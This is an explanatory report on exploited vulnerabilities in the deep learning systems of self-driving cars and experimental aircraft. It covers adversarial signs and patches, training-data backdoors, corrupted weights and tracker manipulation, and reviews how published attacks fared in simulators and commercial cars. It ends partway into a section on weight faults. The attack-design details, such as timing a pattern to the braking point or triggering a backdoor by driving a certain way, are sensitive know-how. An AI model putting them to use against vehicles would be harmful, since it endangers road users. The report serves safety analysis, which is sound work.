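# Consequences of exploited vulnerabilities in deep learning systems that drive cars and fly aircraft

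## Deep learning in cars and aircraft, and how harm is graded

In deep learning, engineers make software by training a neural network instead of writing out rules. They adjust millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. Cars now use such networks to find pedestrians, read road signs and choose a path. In aviation, researchers and manufacturers have built them for collision avoidance, taxiing, landing and drone control. A deep learning component is any part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from a trained network.

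These components fail in ways that ordinary programs do not. A network can label thousands of stop signs correctly and then miss one that has a few stickers on it, even though no line of its code is faulty. A flaw that someone could use to cause harm is a vulnerability, and deliberately using it is an exploit. The harm an exploit does depends largely on factors outside the network, such as the other software between its output and the brakes, the vehicle's speed, and whether a person is watching.

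### From the sensors to the brakes

The usual design of a self-driving car's software is a pipeline of perception, planning and control, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre. Developers split each stage into smaller tasks and usually train a separate model for each task.

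As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as the stop sign or a cyclist, each with a position and a speed. Localisation software works out where the car is by comparing the sensor data with a stored map and with satellite positioning. Planning software predicts how other road users will move and picks a path and a speed. Control software converts these into a steering angle and a brake pressure, which motors and valves carry out. The cycle repeats many times a second.

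Deep learning took hold first and most completely in perception. Planning increasingly relies on it, while control, the last step, often still uses conventional mathematics. In this design the planner works from the list of objects rather than the images, so a stop sign missing from the list does not affect the plan unless the map records a stop there.

Aircraft have much the same chain with different parts. The inputs come from airspeed probes, motion sensors, satellite receivers, radio replies from other aircraft and sometimes cameras. Software estimates the aircraft's position and attitude, guidance software selects a path, and the flight control computer moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. An important difference for safety is that an aeroplane in the air cannot slow down and stop when the system is uncertain, as a car usually can.

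An end-to-end network replaces several links of the chain at once, turning sensor data into a path, or even a steering command, without producing a list of objects in between. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in early 2024, described one such network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. This design avoids the loss of information that comes from reducing a scene to a short list, but it also means engineers have no list to compare with the map or a second sensor. They can still check the final command, but a steering angle alone reveals little about why the network produced it.

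### What is in service in late 2026

The SAE J3016 standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (no driver needed on any road). At level 2 the car steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. At level 4 the car drives itself, but only under set conditions, such as within a particular city. Many cars of both kinds are on public roads.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to an analysis of the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The same data show that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, so for nearly half its driving a crash would endanger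 only people outside the car. They also show that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times, or about five times per thousand miles, so the cars are not entirely unattended.

Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October, including test sites, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's quarterly results. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres under automated control in the third quarter. The service runs commercially in Dubai with no one at the wheel and is still testing in London.

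Driver assistance reaches far more cars. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at the end of the third quarter, 67% more than a year before, and nine EU countries allowed its use, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, published by Tencent News. In September, Tesla also began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi. Tesla has yet to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars and promises it for next year, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. For now, drivers who use Full Self-Driving in their own cars are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

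American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator questions them afterwards. It sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified the Cybercab, with answers due on 30 October 2026. United Nations regulation R155 requires manufacturers in the countries that apply it to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life.

Aviation is nowhere near this stage. Flight control on airliners is still conventional software, with control laws that engineers wrote by hand. Deep learning appears in research prototypes, military trials and drones, where networks already spot obstacles and follow targets. Dassault Aviation has flight-tested two AI cockpit algorithms on the Rafale fighter and is aiming for a version due in the 2030s (*Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI On Rafale Fighter*, AirPro News, 2026). The collision avoidance units that airliners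 carry do not use deep neural networks. The abstract of *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that increasingly rely on such networks, but those networks are experimental replacements for the current units.

Regulators approve aircraft systems before they fly, and neither of the two most influential agencies has finished its rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not replied to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general framework to individual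 fields of aviation.

EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, and a third level of AI, "advanced automation". At that level the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August. The cockpit AI shown at the agency's conference in Cologne a month later was much more modest. One finalist in its competition, FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew organise information and compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot makes the decision.

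The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a plan but no equivalent proposal. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, but gives no dates. In its own roadmap, EASA expected fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). In June 2026, the two agencies agreed to streamline approvals and speed the arrival of automated flight deck technology (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). They also agreed to share information on cyber threats and interference with satellite navigation.

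The obstacle is partly the method of approval. For conventional flight software, a regulator expects every requirement to be traced to the code that meets it and to the tests that exercise that code. A neural network's weights can't be traced to requirements in this way. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning that traditional design assurance is inadequate for such systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends new standards written for AI. One remedy it examines is run-time assurance, in which a simpler mechanism that engineers can check separately overrides the network when its output may be unsafe.

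### Four ways in

An attacker can reach a deep learning component by four routes, and they differ mostly in how much access each one takes.

The first route is an adversarial input, which is a sign, patch, projection or signal designed to make a network give a wrong output. In the classic definition, *f* is the network, *x* is an ordinary image, and the attacker looks for a change *δ*, too small for a person to notice, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*). Patches and stickers relax this definition, since the change may be visible but covers only a small area and looks like dirt or graffiti. Both kinds of change work because training fits a network to statistical patterns, some of which no person would rely on. Dede and colleagues illustrated this on a traffic-sign network, where a sticker-like mark on a "keep right" sign changed the output to "priority road". The attacker doesn't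 need access to the car's computer, but usually needs a copy of the network, or a similar network, to design the mark.

The second kind of attack is to poison the training data, which changes what the network learns. Crude poisoning makes the network perform worse overall, and testers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the network behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, and ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. To poison the data, an attacker needs access to the supply chain. Carmakers buy data and pre-trained models, which Dede and colleagues count among the industry's particular weaknesses, and they keep retraining and updating the networks after the cars are sold.

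An attacker can also change the weights of a trained network, which are stored in memory as numbers. Altering a few well-chosen weights can change the output while the rest of the software runs as before. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* discusses these attacks under fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them on laboratory hardware, not in vehicles, and the attacker must either be physically near the computer or already have some access to it.

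The fourth route is ordinary intrusion into the computer that runs the neural network. It exploits the familiar weaknesses of internet-connected machines, which include most current cars, and is not specific to deep learning. An intruder can falsify the network's inputs or replace the network. If the vehicle's internal barriers are weak, the intruder can also bypass the network and send commands to the brakes. Any estimate of the extra danger from deep learning has to account for this, since someone who already controls the brakes gains little by fooling the cameras.

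In 2021 Dede and colleagues found that the evidence on attacks against AI in cars came only from theory and experiments in laboratories and controlled settings. They warned that wider deployment, which has since happened, could quickly change this.

### How safety standards grade harm

Safety engineers grade a possible failure separately for severity and likelihood. Its severity class describes the worst credible harm the failure could cause, regardless of how likely it is.

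The main standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has four severity classes. S0 means no injuries, S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 means severe or life-threatening injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that the victim may well not survive, or death. Engineers also grade exposure, which is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability, which is how hard it would be for the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm. Exposure is graded from E1 to E4 for all but the most improbable situations, and controllability from C1 to C3 unless control is trivial.

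The three grades together determine how rigorous the development work must be. The standard sets the level with a lookup table, which for S1 and above is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10, the maximum, requires level D, the strictest. A total of 9 requires level C, 8 requires B, 7 requires A, and anything lower requires only normal quality management. For example, a fault that could swing the steering hard over at motorway speed is graded S3, E4 and C3, so it requires level D. If the same fault could arise only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, exposure drops to E1 and the total to 7, so level A is enough, even though the severity is still S3.

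Controllability depends on somebody being able to react. In a driverless taxi, only other road users can, so engineers have little reason to choose anything but C3. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network that runs as built but misreads a sign has not malfunctioned in that sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. Its example scale for physical harm reuses the grades S0 to S3, but the standard replaces exposure with an estimate of how feasible the attack is.

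Aviation has its own scale. The rules for large aeroplanes, which are nearly identical in Europe and the United States, set a target for how rare each class of failure must be. A fifth class, below the four in the table, covers failures with no effect on safety.

| Class | Worst credible effect | Target frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew, some discomfort | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
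| Major | Significantly smaller margins, a crew under strain, possibly injuries | No more than about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew that may not cope reliably, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | No more than about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | No more than about 1 in 1 billion |

The billion-hour figure comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so each was allowed once per billion hours. A thousand aircraft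 of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. Rules for the smallest aeroplanes have been more lenient, allowing about one per million hours.

Engineers apply stricter development processes to software as the severity of a failure rises, rather than measuring it against these numbers directly, because code does not wear out and so has no natural failure rate. The numbers are targets for accidental failures, and it is disputed whether they are meaningful when an attacker chooses the moment of failure.

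The road and aviation scales set different thresholds for their highest grade. A car failure that kills one pedestrian gets S3, the highest grade for cars, and so does one that kills four people. An aircraft failure that kills one passenger would normally count as hazardous, one step below the highest grade. Both scales also grade one vehicle at a time, so a flaw that stops every taxi in a city gets the same severity class as one that stops a single taxi.

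## How a wrong output becomes a dangerous movement, or does not

If a network misses a stop sign in one camera frame, the car will probably stop anyway. The car runs the sign only if the error persists through tracking, any comparison with other sensors or a map, and planning, and lasts until the car is too close to stop. Researchers therefore distinguish component-level success (how often an attack makes the network give a wrong output) from the system-level effect (what the whole vehicle does).

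Most published work tests attacks and defences only on individual components. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving software and found that only about a quarter of the work tested the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the figure was 7.4%. A realistic test needs a closed loop, in which the vehicle's movement changes what its sensors record next. A self-driving test car costs around $250,000 and many of the attacks aim to crash it, so nearly all closed-loop results below come from simulators.

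### Tracking

An object detector processes one frame at a time, and even without an attack it sometimes misses an object in one frame and finds it in the next. Tracking software fills these gaps. It links detections from successive frames into a track, a record of one object's position and velocity, and uses the velocity to estimate where the object will appear next.

The tracker creates a track only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after a much longer run of misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings of 0.2 seconds to create a track and 2 seconds to delete one. At 30 frames per second, that is 6 and 60 frames.

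An attack would then have to fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames to erase a stop sign that the car is already tracking. Jia and colleagues calculated that this takes a success rate above 98% per frame, which no attack published by then had reached. If the frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would have a 30% chance of fooling any particular 60 frames (0.98^60), and one with a 90% success rate would have a chance of about 1 in 550.

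Shen and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran three published stop-sign attacks through a simulated driving system. Their tracker worked at 20 frames per second and deleted a track after 40 missed detections. Two of the attacks never made the car run the sign at any speed from 10 to 30 mph. The third, ShapeShifter, fooled the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres of the sign, but it made the car run the sign only at 10 mph. At that speed the car spent long enough in the last few metres for the tracker to delete the track.

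### Four detectors and no missed stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran a similar test at speeds typical of American roads with stop signs. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the most effective published attacks on four detectors: YOLO v2, v3 and v5, which process an image in a single pass, and the slower, two-step Faster R-CNN. None of the attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt RP2 and FTE from the published descriptions and obtained SIB's sign images from its designers.

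Researchers printed the altered stop signs at full size and filmed them from the viewpoint of an approaching car, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, while the simulator discarded detections as often as the detector had missed the sign in each band. The rest of the car's software was realistic, with a standard tracker and a planner from Baidu's Apollo system.

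The best attack, RP2 on YOLO v2, had a component-level success rate of 71.2%. The average over the five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%. None of the pairings made the car cross the stop line at any of the three speeds.

The reason was that the attacks rarely hid the sign as the car neared its braking point. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the SIB sign, YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames, compared with 100% for a clean sign. The tracker was therefore already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

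The detailed results also show that the 71.2% figure means little. It is an unweighted average over nine distance bands, including five beyond 20 metres where the attack scored nearly 100% but YOLO v2 could not detect a clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack's success rate was 33.1% in the part of the approach that could affect whether the car stopped.

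The simulator discarded detections at random, frame by frame, which probably favoured the car. On a real road, the angle and the light change little between frames, so misses tend to come in runs, and it takes a long run of misses to delete a track. The result of zero violations may therefore be somewhat too reassuring.

### Braking distance

The point at which a car must start braking matters so much because the first metres of braking remove less speed than the later ones. Under steady braking, each metre removes the same amount of kinetic energy, and kinetic energy rises with the square of the speed. If a car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance *d* to stop but starts braking at a shorter distance *b* from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at a speed of *v*√(1 − *b*/*d*).

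A car at 30 mph that needs 15 metres to stop but brakes only 5 metres before an obstacle will hit it at 30 × √(2/3), or about 24 mph. It loses less than a fifth of its speed in the first third of its braking distance. In this example, the car started braking 10 metres, or about three quarters of a second, after the last point at which it could have stopped in time. Even a delay of 0.2 seconds past that point would lead to a collision at about 13 mph.

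A detection error far from an obstacle does no harm if the detector recovers before the car has to brake. The distance the car needs to stop depends on how hard it brakes. Stopping from 30 mph in 15 metres requires hard braking, at about 6 metres per second squared. At the gentler 3.4 metres per second squared that Shen and colleagues used in their planner, the car needs about 26 metres.

Wang and colleagues compared gentle and hard braking at 35 mph, with different tracker settings. With gentle braking and a tracker that deleted a sign after five missed frames, as in the open-source driving software Autoware, the original FTE attack made the car fail to stop in half of the runs. With Apollo's setting of six frames, the car failed to stop in a fifth of runs. With hard braking, it always stopped at both settings. Gentle braking at this speed has to begin about 36 metres from the line, where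 the attack fooled the detector in nearly every frame. Hard braking can begin as late as about 20 metres from the line, and just before that point the detector found the sign in 88% of frames. The finding that published attacks cause no violations therefore depends partly on the car braking hard and late.

### Attacks designed around the whole vehicle

The same researchers then redesigned the attacks. Earlier designers had tried to fool the detector over an arbitrary range of distances. The new version, SysAdv, targets the distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find a sign and the last point at which the car can brake for it. It also accounts for the sign's apparent size to a moving camera, which is inversely proportional to distance, so the sign looks small for most of the approach.

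Each change alone raised the rate of stop-sign violations by 20 to 28 percentage points on average. Together they raised it from zero to about 70 percent. Each figure in the table comes from ten simulated runs, and the researchers left out speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop even for a clean sign.

| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
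| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result for YOLO v5 at 25 mph required a further adjustment to the pattern. At that speed the car can start braking as late as about 10 metres from the line, and the redesigned pattern rarely worked at such short range. Lower speed was safer in this test, but in Shen and colleagues' test violations happened only at the lowest speed, because ShapeShifter worked best close to the sign.

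Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector. In simulation, the original pattern had an average collision rate of 47%, and their redesign raised it to 82%. The 47% is arguably the more important result, because the original pattern's designers did not model a car. At 35 mph, that pattern led to a collision in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. The failure of the published stop-sign attacks evidently does not extend to every kind of object. However, the detection rates for the T-shirt came from digitally altered video, not from people wearing printed shirts.

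All these redesigned attacks assume that the attacker has a full copy of the network. All the driving was simulated, and the researchers say they do not know how well the attacks would work on a real car.

An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues showed that an attack can slightly shift an object's detected position instead of hiding the object for 60 frames. The tracker matches the shifted detection to the same object and estimates that the object is moving sideways. After the detector recovers, the false track can last for up to 2 seconds, and the real object needs 0.2 seconds of detections before it gets a new track. On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks that only hid the object.

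Those clips were recordings, so no car reacted to the error. *ControlLoc* (2024) tested a similar attack on the full Apollo system in a driving simulator, using tracking errors measured in physical experiments. The attack caused a collision or a needless emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average. The rate was 91.3% when the attack made an object appear to move into the car's path and 71.3% when it made one appear to move out. Neither outcome occurred without the attack.

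### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

The attacks above ran against research networks and open driving software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands on sale in the United States, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They did not have the carmakers' networks, so they designed altered signs against two public networks and checked whether those signs fooled the cars. They used three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Only one of the four cars recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, public network, sign and car.

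The attack had no effect in any of three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded in all three runs for the other two, which both tested stop signs on the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks unknown to the attacker.

The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had a reported rate of 89.8% and a reported success against a commercial car, but it failed against all four models. RP2 had a reported rate of only 18.9%, but it was one of the two attacks that worked every time.

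The test could both overstate and understate the danger. The researchers drove the cars themselves, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and judged each attack by whether the car displayed the right sign to the driver. A wrong display shows that the whole sign-recognition system failed, but not that the car would make a wrong movement. Three runs is also a small sample. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a single result of no successes is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, although 28 such results together are much stronger evidence.

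The researchers found what they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its location, however long that took, whereas a tracker typically drops a missing object within about 3 seconds.

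Wang and colleagues think this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, but it cannot be the only one, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks they tried. The car that failed to show the stop sign did have the memory, which only helps if the car detects the sign at least once.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

If a car remembers every sign it detects, hiding a real sign from it is much harder than making it detect a false one. Suppose the car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack fools it each time independently with probability *p*. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time, which has probability *p*^*n*. To create a false sign, it has to work at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

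With ten chances and *p* = 0.9, hiding succeeds about 35% of the time and inventing succeeds almost always. With *p* = 0.3, hiding succeeds about six times in a million, while inventing still succeeds 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues developed a more detailed version, in which *p* varies with distance and the number of chances depends on the car's speed and how quickly it memorises a sign. They used it to reassess the published attacks, each against the detectors it was designed for. RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% of frames to an estimated 6.6% of approaches, and SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's estimated success rate at making a detector report a nonexistent stop sign was 87.6%. Against networks it was not designed for, SIB's estimated rates were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one.

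Assuming independence is a serious simplification, because successive chances involve the same sign, the same network and nearly the same light. An attack that works at one moment is therefore likely to work at the next. In the extreme case, where all ten chances succeed or fail together, hiding a sign and inventing one both have probability *p*. The real probability of hiding a sign with *p* = 0.9 is therefore probably between 35% and 90%, and that of inventing one with *p* = 0.3 between 30% and 97%. Inventing is still at least as easy as hiding for the same *p*, but the gap could be much smaller than the formulas give.

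A single value of *p* also doesn't show how the attack's success varies with distance. If the attack never works for long enough to prevent memorisation on one stretch of road, hiding fails completely, whatever the average. Speed also matters, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars in the car park therefore had about six times as long to detect each sign as they would have had in ordinary traffic, and hiding attacks that failed in the car park might work better on a road.

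Later work supports the idea that it is easier to make a system detect something that isn't there. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images that people take for logos or graffiti but that sign-recognition networks accept as real signs. Two commercial car models accepted them in 97% of runs, even though the researchers had no access to the carmakers' networks. In a simulated driving system, the images caused needless emergency stops every time.

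Older methods for inventing signs caused none in the same simulation, far fewer than the formula for inventing would predict. Tracking is a likely explanation. The formula applies when one successful moment is enough, but a tracker may require four detections in a row before it accepts a new object. Ma and colleagues report a 15.3% success rate for one older method. If the frames were independent, that method would fool any four consecutive frames only about once in 1,800 attempts.

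### Other sensors, maps and prediction

Sensor fusion combines the results from cameras, lidar and radar, so it can stop an error that affects only one of them. Lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera network has missed. It helps less with reading the words on a sign, and the best second source for those is often a map. When Shen and colleagues let their simulated car look up the stop sign on a detailed map, the ShapeShifter attack failed even at 10 mph. A map could not help the four commercial cars, because no map would show a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

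Sensor fusion protects a car only if an attack cannot fool all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed an object whose shape misled both the camera and lidar networks at once. They 3D-printed it and confirmed the effect with real sensors.

The next step, predicting how other road users will move, can make a small error larger. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors and set out the conditions under which an error gets through each stage. One of their examples is a ghost vehicle, which an attacker creates by sending false laser signals to a lidar. A ghost has to be very close to trigger hard braking directly, and creating one within 5 metres is difficult with modern lidars, but creating one at medium distance is more feasible. If that ghost appears in every frame and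 seems to be moving towards the car's lane, the prediction software extends its path into the lane, and the planner brakes hard to avoid it. The analysis relies largely on expert judgement, and the researchers demonstrated only some of the paths an error can take through the system.

Planning can be just as sensitive, because a planner often has to decide whether an object is in the car's lane. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on cars that share sensor data, in which one car sends object positions that are wrong by up to half a metre. In closed-loop simulation, this was enough to make a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the receiving car's lane, so the car braked on a clear road. It also made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way, so the car hit it without braking. In the worst case, the car was still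 travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The paper also describes a defence that detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs.

End-to-end networks lack most of these checkpoints. They have no separate tracker to fill in missed detections, and they combine camera and lidar data inside the network. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras of two such networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a driving simulator. They scored each drive out of 100 by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. Continuous blurring cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring about two of the 20 frames each second cut it to 36.

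Interfuser, whose safety controller limits the network's commands, scored 70 under the same occasional blurring, close to its normal 74. Under continuous blurring, it scored 1.5. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because the researchers used a single 1.1-kilometre route and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The collapse under continuous blurring is harder to dismiss, and neither intact lidar data nor the safety controller prevented it.

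### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. Shen and colleagues list its view among the early beliefs that later research overturned, but whole-vehicle tests have since supported part of its argument. Attacks that fooled a detector in more than half of all frames did not make a simulated car miss a single stop sign, and most of them had no effect on commercially available cars. A 71% attack success rate therefore does not mean a 71% chance of a crash.

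The opposing argument is that these attacks failed more because of the attackers' methods than because of the strength of the cars. The attackers had tried to fool as many frames as possible, but most frames do not matter. When Wang and colleagues targeted the frames that do, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% with the tracker still in place.

Much of the disagreement depends on what an attacker knows about the car's network. The redesigned stop-sign attack relied on a full copy of the network, and the 2024 survey of such attacks by Wang and colleagues lists no test of it on a commercial car. The sceptics currently have the better evidence on hiding signs from an unfamiliar car, but not on making a car detect signs that aren't there, because the images made by Ma and colleagues did this on two commercial models without any inside knowledge.

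Carmakers cannot solve both problems by adjusting the memory alone. A car that forgets signs sooner, or waits for more detections before accepting one, is harder to fool with an invented sign but more likely to miss a real one.

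## What attacked cars do: collisions, needless braking, blocked roads and diverted trips

When an error gets past tracking and planning, what the car does depends largely on which network made the error. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted the published experiments by cause and outcome in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their search for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 returned 9,748 results, which they narrowed to 21 that attacked a deep learning component and reported a failure of the whole vehicle. Eighteen concern cars and three drones.

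| Error in the network | What the vehicle then did |
|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | Left its lane or the road, and sometimes hit a wall or another roadside object |
| Real object missed, or false object detected | Changed speed without cause, or crashed |
| Traffic light misread, or wrong driving decision | Ignored the signal, or hit another vehicle |

Thirteen of the studies attacked perception, seven attacked end-to-end networks and one attacked planning. None attacked the networks that estimate the car's position or control its movement.

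The taxonomy shows which failures are possible, but not how often attacks cause them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that reported no vehicle failure, and most of the studies they included used simulators. Only one included study reported crashes into pedestrians. The team suggests that pedestrians may be hard to target, but it is at least as likely that few researchers have tried. In the earlier T-shirt test, even the original pattern made simulated cars hit the pedestrian in nearly half of runs.

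### Missed and late detections

Cao and colleagues 3D-printed a traffic cone, shaped to look broken, that they hid from both camera and lidar, and cars ran into it. In another of the 21 studies, researchers put an altered pattern, disguised as an advertisement, on the back of a truck. The adaptive cruise control of the car behind either missed the truck or overestimated its distance. This error most endangers the people in the following car, which is much lighter than the truck.

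SlowTrack, also among the 21, delays detection instead of preventing it. The attack makes the camera network detect many objects that aren't there, and the car's software falls behind while processing them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that it led to a crash in 95% of attempts. A delay of a fraction of a second can be enough to cause a crash, as in the earlier braking example.

Two of the studies used backdoors. In one, a pattern on a billboard made the network steer right, off the road. In the other, a particular combination of speed and position made a network for driving in congested traffic accelerate the victim's car into the vehicle in front. An attacker could produce this trigger by driving a certain way, with no sticker or sign for a bystander to see.

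The driving scores that Sahu and colleagues published also show who would be hurt, because each collision or traffic violation multiplies the score by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Transfuser's score of 36 under occasional blurring is 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, which corresponds to two collisions with vehicles. When the attack blurred every fourth frame, the score was 18, which corresponds to one collision with a pedestrian and two with vehicles.

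Transfuser steered well throughout that second drive, averaging 0.13 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.23 metres without an attack. The collisions therefore probably came from failing to slow down for others. Interfuser, the network with a safety controller, hit a pedestrian and ran a red light in one of the drives where the attack added false objects to the camera images. Each of these results comes from a single drive.

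### Leaving the lane

A steering error can take a car into oncoming traffic, a wall or people on the pavement, and it leaves little time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 100 km/h, a car turned two degrees off course crosses that gap in about 0.9 seconds. A supervising driver may not correct the error in time even when watching the road, and almost certainly won't when looking elsewhere.

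Attackers in the 21 studies caused such errors with lines painted at junctions, patterns on billboards and patches that looked like dirt on the road. The painted lines pointed the opposite way to the bend, and the car turned the wrong way. Nearly all the steering attacks targeted end-to-end networks.

The best-known demonstrations used Tesla cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on a road, and a Model S under Autopilot steered towards the oncoming lane. The car's lane-detection network had learned to follow faint and broken markings, which helps on worn roads, and it treated the stickers as a lane line. One of the 21 studies is a later academic version of this work, in which three white dots had the same effect.

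In 2020, the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle stroke of the 3. Two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85 mph and began to speed up, and the driver braked. Both cars used a Mobileye camera system. In McAfee's limited tests, a newer version of the camera did not make this mistake, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras in new cars.

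Both results are now mainly of historical interest. Tesla has since moved to the end-to-end network described above, and the later tests on commercial cars found that altered signs rarely fooled them, although invented signs usually did. Those tests did not cover lane markings, so they do not show whether current cars would still follow three stickers.

### Corrupted weights

*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, tests what happens when a single weight in a driving network is wrong. It studies hardware faults, such as those caused by cosmic radiation, but an attacker who changed the weight in the same way would do the same damage to the network.

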